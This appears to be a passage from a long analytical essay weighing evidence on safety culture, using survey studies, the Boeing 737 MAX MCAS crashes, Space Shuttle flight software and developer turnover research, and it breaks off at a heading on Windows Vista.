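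Statoil took over running the platform in 2003, so conditions may have changed after the survey. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, blame "a culture of business performance optimization" for drawing safety-critical work into the pursuit of better results. They also credit the crew's imagination with preventing a disaster. Their account thus treats the same workforce as both the product of a bad culture and the reason nobody died.

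A second comparison comes from a Dutch air force helicopter squadron, which Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker surveyed in September 2013 (*'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, 2022). For each of 28 topics, members chose which of five descriptions best fitted their squadron, ranging from "pathological" to "generative", the most mature. Of the 76 members, 31 replied, and they rated the squadron highly on most topics. That October, one of its helicopters struck a light post with its rotor while taxiing.

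The survey had found that the squadron's members spoke openly and felt free to act on their own judgement. But according to the inquiry, the co-pilot noticed the light post and did not mention it because he thought it was far enough away. The crew had also refused a parking spot they considered too small, and then carried on without the ground marshaller. A mature culture is supposed to encourage people to refuse unsafe instructions, yet the inquiry treated the crew's independence as part of the cause.

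Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the survey predicted the opposite of what happened, but one accident at one squadron cannot support that conclusion. They also did the matching of the inquiry's findings to the survey's levels themselves, and they had an accident to study only because the squadron was unlucky. The survey did contain a warning. When asked what happens after a safety report, 39% of people answered that nothing changes, which was the most common answer. The inquiry noted that a helicopter had hit a container in a similar accident three years earlier.

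Following Antonsen, they treat the inquiry as the more accurate description, since investigators are more thorough and have no reason to flatter the squadron. But the investigators knew about the light post. If hindsight distorts such reports, the disagreement may come from errors in the inquiry. Either explanation gives the sceptics some support, because either the surveys failed to detect a bad culture or the investigators imagined one.

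Questionnaires are also limited because people answer them cautiously. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) describes a 2010 assessment of Norway's rail administration in which interviews gave a different picture from the questionnaires. Rolfsen considers questionnaires alone insufficient. A follow-up a year later found that the administration had worked hard on improvements, but that the organisational failings they were meant to fix had also hampered them.

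### Safety climate and injuries

A single case can count against a method without showing how well it works on average. To measure this, researchers have pooled many studies that compare safety climate with injuries.

Michael Christian and colleagues combined about 90 studies in *Workplace safety* (2009). Workers' ratings of safety climate had a correlation of about −0.4 with accidents and injuries when averaged over a work group, but only about −0.15 when taken individually. The group correlation is stronger because averaging cancels out the differences between cheerful and gloomy workers and leaves what the group has in common.

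The figures do not show whether the climate or the injuries came first. Many of the original studies asked workers about the climate and their past injuries in the same questionnaire, and a worker who has been injured may well think that managers don't care about safety. Jeremy Beus and colleagues therefore examined the two directions separately in *Safety climate and injuries* (2010). Both correlations were modest, between −0.2 and −0.3, but past injuries predicted an organisation's climate somewhat better than its climate predicted later injuries. The link from climate to later injuries also weakened when researchers counted injuries over a longer period.

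The sceptics are partly right, because accidents change what people say about the culture, and this explains some of the apparent effect of culture on accidents. But culture also predicts accidents. Beus and colleagues found that the most reliable predictor of injuries was whether workers thought management was committed to safety, which is close to safety culture as defined here.

A correlation of −0.25 means that climate accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Suppose researchers rank 200 factories by climate and split them in half. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58 of the 100 factories with worse climates will have more injuries than the median factory, compared with about 42 of the 100 with better climates. The difference is real, but an inspector who used climate to pick out dangerous factories would often be wrong.

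The FAA's literature review reaches a much more confident conclusion. Key and colleagues found 538 publications from 1980 to 2022 and kept 184. They report that the links between culture and outcomes such as accidents, injuries and staff turnover are robust across countries and safety-critical industries, and infer that it is "reasonable to hypothesize" that improving a culture will bring better results. Calling this a hypothesis is fair, because testing it requires changing a culture and measuring what follows. Good managers may be the cause of both a good climate and few injuries, in which case a campaign to improve the climate alone might achieve nothing.

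### Leaks and reactors

*Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) counted leaks of oil and gas rather than injuries, which makes it more relevant to disasters, because many major offshore accidents begin with such leaks. It used survey answers from 2,188 employees of one company on 28 offshore installations. Installations with a worse safety climate had more leaks over the following 12 months. Climate also explained more of the differences between installations than technical indicators did, which counts against the idea that the surveys merely identify old equipment.

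But climate was also correlated with leaks in the 12 months *before* the survey. Some installations may simply leak every year, and their crews know it. Suppose bad climate correlates at 0.4 with last year's leaks, and last year's leaks correlate at 0.6 with this year's (both figures are invented). Bad climate would then correlate at about 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 with this year's leaks even if it had no effect on them. Comparing installations that leaked equally often the year before would test this.

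With only 28 installations, an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant by the usual test. A real but weaker effect would probably be missed, and an effect that reaches significance is likely to look larger than it is. Earlier attempts to connect Norwegian survey data with warning signs of major accidents had been inconclusive.

In a study published in 2014, Stephanie Morrow and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 employees at 63 nuclear power sites in the United States and compared their answers with measures of plant performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. Sites with better survey scores tended to perform better in the same year, but the evidence about later performance was more tentative. With 63 sites, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the effects the study could detect were not trivial.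 Because the survey covered nearly every operating site, it avoids the selection problem that accident reports have. The order of events is still a problem, because employees may give gloomier answers after their reactor has shut down unexpectedly.

These two studies are the best reply to the sceptics. Nobody chose the installations or the reactors because they had suffered a disaster, and the measure of safety climate came from employees rather than investigators. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, recommend regular culture assessments to offshore companies but say only that the results "hold promise" as early signs of trouble, a position that seems about right.

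### From minor injuries to catastrophes

Even a firm link between climate and minor injuries would tell us little about catastrophes. Suppose that there are 100 chemical plants, half with a good climate and half with a bad one, and that a bad climate doubles the rate of everything that can go wrong. At a plant with a good climate, two workers a year have a minor injury, and a catastrophe happens once in 1,000 years. Researchers who follow all the plants for ten years should expect these totals:

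| | 50 plants with a good climate | 50 plants with a bad climate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injuries | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Catastrophes | 0.5 | 1 |

The researchers will have no doubt from the injuries that climate matters, but they will learn almost nothing from the catastrophes. There is a 22% chance that no catastrophe will happen, and a less than 50% chance that the plants with a bad climate will have more catastrophes than the others. To have a good chance of detecting the doubled rate, the researchers would need about 70 catastrophes, which would take around 450 years.

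It is tempting to reason through the injuries instead: climate predicts injuries, injuries predict catastrophes, so climate predicts catastrophes. Correlations don't carry over like that. If a bad climate has a correlation of 0.25 with injuries, and injuries have an (invented) correlation of 0.25 with the risk of catastrophe, then the correlation between a bad climate and catastrophe can lie anywhere within

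0.25 × 0.25 ± √((1 − 0.25²) × (1 − 0.25²)) = 0.0625 ± 0.9375

which is a range from −0.875 to 1. If climate affects catastrophes only by way of whatever causes the injuries, the correlation is 0.0625, too small to matter much in practice.

Before the Texas City explosion, BP judged safety largely by how often its workers were hurt, and those figures were improving. Silbey relates that the company took this as a sign that it was also controlling the dangers built into its plants. This was a mistake, because people can avoid slips and falls by watching their step, but preventing an explosion depends on design, maintenance and money.

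Climate surveys provide even less direct evidence about design faults. A factory worker who skips a safety check may lose a finger, so researchers survey the same people whose injuries they count. If a programmer leaves a condition out of fuel software, the victims will be on an aircraft that another company built, perhaps ten years later. The avionics supplier's own injury record will consist of falls on the stairs and sore wrists, and a climate survey could predict those perfectly without providing any information about the supplier's code.

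### Pilots, designers and programmers

Surveys in European aviation have come closer to covering the people who design aircraft. *Learning Curve* (Kirwan, Reader and colleagues, 2019) describes a questionnaire of about 55 items that air traffic organisations in 33 European states have used. The researchers later adapted it for pilots, airlines and manufacturers.

The pilots' survey received 7,239 replies from 33 airlines. Pilots at traditional network airlines gave higher scores than those at low-cost and cargo airlines, especially on fatigue and company support. Pilots on insecure contracts tended to give lower scores than those with permanent jobs. This helps the sceptics' case, because it suggests that culture surveys partly measure people's terms of employment.

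At Airbus, the researchers surveyed the design organisation, which had about 2,000 of the company's 70,000 employees. Fewer people took part than they had hoped, but the results were positive. In workshops afterwards, designers and managers insisted that they must resolve any safety defect before continuing, even if it delayed production. Some said that sensitivity to safety varied greatly between departments, so nobody should assume that the result held for all of Airbus. At Boeing's European research arm, scores were also generally good. Staff there had so few workplace accidents that they collected little data on near-misses, and the company responded with more hazard reporting and safety walks. These measures may well have made the offices and laboratories safer, but they address a different danger from the one in a flight control program.

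Kirwan and colleagues judge the surveys by how well the questions fitted each organisation and what benefits people saw in them, such as confirmation of strengths and ideas for improvement. Comparing the scores with accidents would be nearly impossible because, according to the EUROCONTROL paper, aircraft registered in the European Union had no major accident in commercial air transport in the seven years before it was published. The paper calls the questionnaire scientifically validated, but a questionnaire can be valid in the sense that its questions fit together and different groups understand them alike, even if its scores don't predict accidents.

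None of these studies measured the safety culture of a team that writes safety-critical software and then counted its programs' dangerous failures. The nearest equivalent is a study of commercial software, *Accelerate* (2018), for which Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim collected more than 23,000 survey responses from people who develop and run software. They found that teams with an open culture, in which people share bad news freely, also released software more quickly and reliably. One of their measures was how often a change caused a failure that needed fixing.

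This is some evidence that culture affects code, but the same people described both the culture and the failures, usually in the same questionnaire. A programmer who likes her team may rate both generously. Most of those failures also appeared soon after a release, when the team could undo the change within hours, whereas a missing condition in a fuel program may cause no visible problem for years.

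## Boeing and the 737 MAX

In flight software, the 737 MAX is the closest thing to a test of the rival explanations. Boeing had built 737s for half a century and worked under the usual standards, yet a flight control function it added to the 737 MAX played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people. The investigations exposed records that manufacturers normally keep private. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account. Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after receiving about 600,000 pages of documents.

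### What MCAS did

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. Boeing kept the basic design of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967, and fitted larger engines that burn less fuel. These sat further forward than the old ones and tended to push the nose up when it was already high. In a tight turn at high speed, the control column would have felt too light to meet the regulations. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program in the flight control computer that pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

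The final version worked like this:

1. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
2. If the angle was too high while the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand, MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second until it reached a limit.
3. The pilot could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column.
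4. If the sensor still showed a high angle about five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again.

The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees, and only if another sensor confirmed that the aircraft was in a hard turn. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also behaved badly near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. Low-speed stalls don't involve hard turns, so Boeing also removed the need for confirmation from the other sensor. After these changes, one wrong sensor reading could trigger a much larger stabiliser movement.

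Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, realised what was happening and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the stabiliser's movements or how the crew had stopped them.

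The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and after 13 minutes the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157.

The Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), lists nine contributing factors. Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarises the report as concluding that Boeing was the catalyst but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. The investigators told the victims' families that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

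Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, blamed MCAS for the crash. The NTSB agreed about MCAS's role but complained that the report neglected the crew's performance. It also thought a bird had probably damaged the sensor, while the Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault. Neither dispute clears Boeing, because a design that depends on pilots has to allow for ordinary pilots, and it also has to allow for birds occasionally hitting sensors.

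### How Boeing rated the danger

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS "major" in normal flight, as the NTSB reported in 2019, and "hazardous" in a less usual range of speeds and manoeuvres. It rated the loss of MCAS "minor". If Boeing had rated a false activation "catastrophic", it could not have relied on one sensor, because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe.

These ratings depended on how fast pilots would react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, sets out the assumption. A pilot would take one second to recognise the fault and three more to respond, and in that time MCAS would move the stabiliser by

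4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees

which a pilot should be able to overcome. The team found no studies that supported the four seconds. The figure comes from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and the three-second reaction time goes back to an era when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events that they expected.

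Boeing also had contrary evidence from its own simulator test in November 2012, in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA, though the company was not required to. After the 2016 redesign, MCAS could move the stabiliser its full 2.5 degrees in less than ten seconds.

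The Joint Authorities Technical Review also questioned the arithmetic. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for a "hazardous" failure, Boeing's assessment took credit for a probability of 10⁻³ that the aircraft would be in the relevant range of speeds and manoeuvres, so the failure itself could be a thousand times more frequent:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

In the team's view, the 10⁻³ was meant for choosing flight tests, not for calculations like this one.

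MCAS may nevertheless have been as reliable as its ratings demanded. A false reading triggered it on three known flights in the 22 months before the MAX was grounded. If an average of 150 aircraft were in service (a guess) and each flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flew about 825,000 hours. That gives a rate of

3 / 825,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

which is below the 10⁻⁵ that regulators tolerate for a "major" failure. Three events are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the main error was in judging how bad a false activation would be, rather than how often it would happen.

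The rules for modified aircraft made this error harder to notice. They required Boeing to examine each change and the areas it affected. The angle-of-attack sensors had not changed and MCAS did not affect them, so nothing in the rules drew attention to how a sensor might affect MCAS. Boeing also did not consistently update its safety assessments as the design changed, and the House committee found that Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures after the redesign.

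### Whether software caused the crashes

No investigation has attributed the crashes to a programming error in MCAS. The code followed its detailed requirements, so the crashes end aviation's clean software record only if requirements count as part of the software.

If the 737 MAX crashes don't count against the safety record of software developed under DO-178, that record still supports the case that DO-178 produces correct code. But the record then means much less than it seems to, because any number of aircraft could crash in the same way without counting against it.

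If faults in requirements count as software faults, software contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths. The same standard would then have to be applied to older accidents, such as the Lufthansa overrun at Warsaw in 1993, in which software that met its requirements delayed the brakes. MCAS was certainly not perfect in Rushby's sense of the word.

The broader reading is more useful, because Boeing repaired MCAS by changing its rules. The first two safety issues in the FAA's review (2021) were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands. According to Boeing, the new version activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column.

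Rushby had suggested a similar protection in 2011. A simple monitor would check whether a system was breaking a safety requirement. If it was, other systems would ignore that system's output. This turns a malfunction into a loss of function. For MCAS, it would have replaced a failure that Boeing rated "hazardous" with one it rated "minor".

MCAS did, however, break some of Boeing's requirements. An internal document required that it never work against the pilots in an objectionable way, and that it not hinder them in pulling out of a dive. MCAS violated both requirements in the crashes. Their intention was lost when they were turned into detailed rules for the program, the step that Rushby had suspected of being the weak point.

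It is also unclear whether Boeing followed the regulations. The House report criticises the regulatory system for approving a "compliant airplane" that crashed twice. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's (2020) fact sheet on a reform bill says that using only one of the sensors contradicted an FAA requirement. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought MCAS might count as a stall identification system, in which case its vulnerability to a single failure would not meet the accepted guidance. The rules were inadequate if Boeing complied with them, but if it didn't, the problem was a failure to enforce rules that may have been sound.

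### Schedule, money and designees

Boeing had strong reasons to make the MAX seem like the previous 737. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator before switching to the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

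According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed. In the same year, managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a computed airspeed that could be compared with the measured one, citing its cost and the risk that it would lead to simulator training.

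The project was also under ordinary schedule and budget pressure. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from avionics retesting to save money. This is weaker evidence than the meeting minutes, because most large projects have deadlines and budgets, which stand out in hindsight. The minutes recorded the reason for a decision while people were making it.

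The designees saw much of the danger. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot's trim commands, a designee raised concerns about faulty readings. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that the pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

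Boeing's engineers knew enough to ask the right questions, and some did speak up, but their colleagues explained the concerns away. The committee found that the designees, who were supposed to represent the FAA, did not take these matters to it. This is the strongest evidence that Boeing's trouble was not simply a lack of experience.

In a survey that Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of the designees who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They replied two years before the first crash, so hindsight cannot have influenced their answers. The results would mean more with similar figures for Airbus, or for Boeing in the 1990s.

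The House committee wrote of a "culture of concealment", but the US Department of Justice reached a narrower conclusion. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training. The department stated in the settlement that the misconduct was neither pervasive nor facilitated by senior management. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The department was concerned with a crime and who had committed it, so its conclusion doesn't show that managers had handled the hazard well. But it is a reason not to treat a few people's messages as the attitude of a whole company.

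### Lost experience and contract programmers

There is less evidence that MCAS went wrong because experienced engineers had left. Boeing did bring back retired employees in 2018 to keep its 737 factory running, but it had finished designing MCAS years earlier. Its KC-46 military tanker, based on the 767, already had a version of MCAS that compared two sensors. Boeing still had that knowledge, but the MAX programme didn't use it.

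The programme's organisation may explain part of this. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told committee staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He also did not know about the ten-second test. He relied on advice from engineers he did not directly supervise.

The regulator also lacked experience. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, some engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the MAX. The FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through separate groups. The review team believes that if the technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a formal analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. That analysis would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface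 that pilots move with the control column.

In June 2019 Bloomberg reported that Boeing and its suppliers had used contract programmers, some paid as little as $9 an hour, while Boeing was laying off experienced engineers. The article named two Indian companies, HCL Technologies and Cyient, and described work on flight displays and test equipment. Boeing said it had not relied on either company for MCAS, and HCL said it had no connection with the MAX's problems. No official investigation has linked low-paid contractors to MCAS, although many people took the article as an explanation of the crashes. Since the MCAS code followed its requirements, better-paid programmers would probably have produced the same behaviour unless they had questioned those requirements.

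A better example of trouble with a supplier is the alert that was supposed to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Software from Collins Aerospace, an established American avionics company, made the alert work only if the airline had bought an optional display. More than 80% of MAX aircraft therefore had no working alert. Boeing tested the software in July 2015 and missed the problem. It found the problem in August 2017, but planned to wait until 2020 to correct it and did not tell airlines. Collins wrongly believed that Boeing had told the airlines.

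Boeing said it had not relied on HCL or Cyient for this software either. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, and nobody can be sure it would have saved either aircraft. But the case shows that an experienced supplier and an experienced manufacturer can both miss a fault, and that finding it helps little if each thinks the other has warned the customers.

### Four explanations

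The *hazard assessment* explanation is that Boeing used an accepted method that was bad at finding this kind of danger. It fits the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, which came from FAA guidance, and the rule that kept attention away from the sensors. It cannot explain why Boeing kept that assumption after its own pilot had taken ten seconds to respond.

Another explanation is that delegation failed. The FAA handed a large share of approvals to Boeing's designees and did not understand MCAS well enough to judge their work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review argues that extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. Other countries delegate too, so the problem was probably weak oversight combined with pressure on the designees.

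*Culture* explains why good questions had no effect. Some of the reviewers' interviews support this explanation. In them, Boeing engineers described their work as meeting individual certification requirements, without necessarily appreciating the safety reasons behind them. Rushby feared this kind of compliance from companies without a tradition of safety, but Boeing is one of the oldest companies in the industry.

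Commercial incentives could lie behind all three. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, which gave it a reason to describe MCAS as a small change. That description reduced the FAA's scrutiny and made awkward questions unwelcome. But Airbus was competing for the same customers and also put new engines on an old design, without comparable accidents. Its aircraft started with a different control system and three angle-of-attack sensors, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that competition alone doesn't lead to a system like MCAS.

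The best account combines these explanations: Boeing had a financial motive, the assessment method and weak oversight made the error possible, and culture determined what happened when someone objected. The case counts against the simplest version of the standards explanation, because a large body of written rules did not prevent the error. It also counts against the idea that long experience and slow change are enough for safety. The MAX was the twelfth variation on a 1967 design, and pilots knew nothing about MCAS partly because Boeing wanted to keep the aircraft familiar.

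### Boeing since the crashes

Congress responded with a law requiring an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture and its system of designees. The panel's 24 members started work in early 2023. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, looked at seven surveys, visited six sites and conducted over 250 interviews. Their report, which the FAA published in February 2024, found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Many employees were unsure how to use the company's systems for reporting problems. Boeing had reorganised its designees to make retaliation harder, but managers could still punish them, for example through their pay.

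The interviews measure culture more directly than inferences from a crash do, though the panel had no comparable study of another manufacturer and its members knew about MCAS. The panel also studied the company as it was in 2023, ten years after the meeting about how to describe MCAS.

On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX above Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and closed it without replacing the four bolts that held it in place. They also had not recorded opening it, so nobody knew to check it.

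In its 2025 report, the NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow its procedure for removing parts. Boeing had struggled with that procedure for at least ten years, and the NTSB also criticised the FAA for not making the company correct such repeated problems. Inexperience was also a factor, as only one of the 24 people on the door team had ever opened a door plug, and he was on holiday.

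This accident is evidence that people can fail to follow a written procedure for years, but it is poor evidence about software because different people made a different kind of mistake. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a designee to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, although the designee had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

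## What happens when experienced engineers leave or the work is contracted out

The designees who questioned MCAS knew Boeing's aircraft well. Rushby was more worried about companies where nobody would know enough to ask such questions. In 2011 he warned that the industry was moving much of its software work, including the checking, to companies in developing countries, which he said had "no tradition of a safety culture". These companies' designees are outside consultants, who may lack tacit knowledge of the software and the system around it. He added that the manufacturers that assemble the aircraft now monitor their subcontractors less closely than before.

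The trends are worrying only if factors outside DO-178B explain part of the good record. Rushby gave no figures for how much work had moved, how the new companies performed, or how closely manufacturers used to watch their suppliers. He also offered no evidence for his separate claim about developing countries.

In his 2007 slides, Rushby also blamed off-the-shelf components for the loss of safety culture. He complained that heavy subcontracting gives manufacturers and regulators little visibility into subsystem design, so they have to approve an aircraft without looking inside its parts. This would be just as true if the supplier were nearby.

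"Outsourcing" combines at least three changes. If a manufacturer hands its fuel software to a company in another country, the programmer is far from the person who wrote the requirements and may work different hours. A contract also governs their work, so a question may cost money or show that somebody made a mistake. And the new programmer may never have seen a fuel system fail. Each of these changes can happen without the others. A company can staff an office abroad with its own experienced engineers, hire a contractor who has done the same job for 20 years, or replace its experienced staff with graduates in the same office.

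### The Space Shuttle's flight software

The builders of the Space Shuttle's main flight program kept detailed error records for decades and later published some of them, which few builders of safety-critical software have done. *Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988) explains that the Shuttle relied on computers more than any earlier aircraft or spacecraft. In conventional aircraft, cables and linkages connected the pilot's controls to the control surfaces, but the Shuttle was fully "fly-by-wire", so the pilot's commands went through computers.

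Contractors wrote the Space Shuttle's software from the start. Rockwell built the orbiter and had hoped to subcontract its software to IBM, but NASA gave IBM a separate contract and had a division of the Johnson Space Center monitor the work closely. A second contractor independently checked the software. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) used error data from IBM and the second contractor to describe how that checking worked in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*.

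The journalist Charles Fishman reported in *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) that the last 11 versions of the program, which had grown to 420,000 lines, contained a total of 17 errors. He put the figure for a comparable commercial program at 5,000. Some admirers claimed the software was "perfect" or "bug free", which a column in Communications of the ACM calls untrue.

James Orr, an engineer on the program from before the first flight, describes its most dangerous errors in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015). He recounts that in September 1981, astronauts were simulating an emergency landing in Spain when all four main computers froze. In the simulation, the third engine had failed about one second after the second engine, which interrupted a routine before it had finished setting itself up. When the routine restarted, it jumped into unrelated code. The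 first Shuttle crew had already flown with this error in their software. In the simulation, the separate backup system took over, so a crew in flight might have survived.

Even a conscientious audit depends on whether the auditors understand what the software has to do. According to the National Academies, when IBM found an error, it corrected it and searched the rest of the program for similar ones. In this case, its engineers audited all the other routines that needed more than one pass to finish. They still missed an error that could have cut off fuel to the small jets that steer the vehicle. They had looked at the right variable, but the requirements for two kinds of aborted launch were confusing, and they explained the problem away. IBM discovered the error in 1986, after 24 missions had flown with it.

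Contractors can also raise doubts with their client, as IBM's engineers and managers did in August 1984 when they told NASA about a possible fault in the timing of the commands that separate the booster rockets. Orr puts the chance of the bad timing at one in six. NASA first judged that the hardware would tolerate it, but had the hardware tested quickly anyway, and it failed. NASA stopped the preparations hours before the planned launch. After the programmers had written a correction, a senior manager delayed the launch further in case anyone had more to report.

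The Shuttle software group changed owners three times in the 1990s. IBM sold it to Loral in 1994, Lockheed Martin bought most of Loral in 1996, and the work passed to United Space Alliance, NASA's main contractor for Shuttle operations, in 1998. *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* (Orr, 2010) acknowledges that morale problems and workforce instability were worst between 1993 and 1998. If losing people and changing employers quickly made software dangerous, there should be evidence of it from those years.

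Orr's 2015 account lists seven errors in the space shuttle's software that could have killed a crew. Six were on board during missions and one during a launch attempt. Engineers had found all seven by September 1988, when flights resumed after the loss of Challenger, and they found no others as serious before the last flight in 2011.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because fatal errors were so rare. Orr reports that about one in 50 of the errors in the software for ascent and re-entry could have killed a crew. If each version contained about 1.5 errors, as Fishman's figures imply, and the group wrote five versions during the unstable years (an invented number), the chance of finding no fatal errors in those versions would have been:

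| Errors per version | Expected fatal errors in five versions | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, as before | 0.15 | 86% |
| 3, twice as many | 0.3 | 73% |
| 15, ten times as many | 1.5 | 21% |

Even if the group had made twice as many mistakes, it would probably still have had a clean record. The record is evidence against a collapse in quality, but it can't show whether quality got somewhat worse.

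Testing improved at about the same time, which might have hidden any decline. Before the first flight, Orr had only three hours of test time each weekend, so an 18-hour test took at least six weeks. By 1991 NASA had put new computers in the whole fleet, and testers could run up to six three-computer tests at once instead of one. The program was also changing slowly. The group's methods had become so specialised for small changes that testing a large new function needed separate guidance.

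The sales transferred the group with its records and routines, so many of the same people kept working on the same program for a different employer. The case shows that an experienced team can survive several changes of contract. It would have been a much better test of Rushby's warning if NASA had given the program to engineers who had never worked on it.

A review of cost-cutting in the Shuttle programme, published by NASA, found no unacceptable new risks but said the agency had to keep enough skilled and experienced civil servants. NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) asked for the staff needed to prevent "the erosion of flight-safety critical processes" and warned that past success did not rule out problems. After the loss of Columbia, the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers (2003), a union, argued that downsizing and contracting out had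 harmed the agency's ability to pass on technical knowledge and oversee contractors. The union had an interest in protecting jobs, and Columbia broke up because foam had damaged its wing, not because of software. But the first two reviews came before the accident, so hindsight can't explain their concerns.

### People who leave and people who arrive

More data is available for ordinary commercial software. In *Organizational Volatility and its Effects on Software Defects* (2010), Audris Mockus studied a large software project at Avaya, a telecommunications company. He used records of who had changed which code, and when people had joined or left, to estimate the probability that customers would report a defect. Customers were more likely to report defects in code if people had recently left the part of the organisation responsible for it. Newcomers made no clear difference.

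Newcomers may have looked harmless because their managers gave them easy work. Minghui Zhou and Mockus found some support for this in *Developer Fluency* (2010). In a large project, the number of tasks a new developer completed each month levelled off within about a year, but the tasks kept getting harder and more central to the project for at least three years. A company that loses most of its veterans at once can't wait three years to give the central work to someone else.

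*Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (2015), by Matthieu Foucault and colleagues, found the opposite pattern in five open-source projects, where modules with more activity by newcomers had more defects. Volunteers largely choose their own tasks, so newcomers may take on code that a manager would have kept from them. If that is the reason, the two studies conflict less than they seem to, and inexperienced people do more damage when nobody limits what they work on.

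The main problem with Mockus's result is that people rarely leave at random. They leave when a product is in decline, when the company is cutting costs or when a project has become miserable, and any of these could also cause defects. A reorganisation may bring new deadlines as well as departures. To rule out these other causes, researchers would need departures unrelated to the work, such as retirements at a fixed age.

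Average turnover can also understate the risk of losing knowledge. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), Peter Rigby and colleagues counted the source files that no remaining developer knew after others had left Google's Chrome project and a project at Avaya. The worst losses were more than three times the expected loss. Losing two people whose code nobody else knows may do more harm than losing ten who each shared their code with a colleague.

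A code repository doesn't contain everything the author knew about the code. In *Succession* (2009), Mockus compared more than 1,000 pairs of developers where one had taken over the other's code. Successors were less productive relative to their predecessors when the work had moved offshore, and also when the predecessor had worked mainly on a single project. The second result fits the idea of tacit knowledge, because people who have spent years on one program probably know more about it that they have never explained. But lower productivity doesn't necessarily mean less safe software, since a successor may be slower because they are more careful.

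### Predicting failures in Windows Vista

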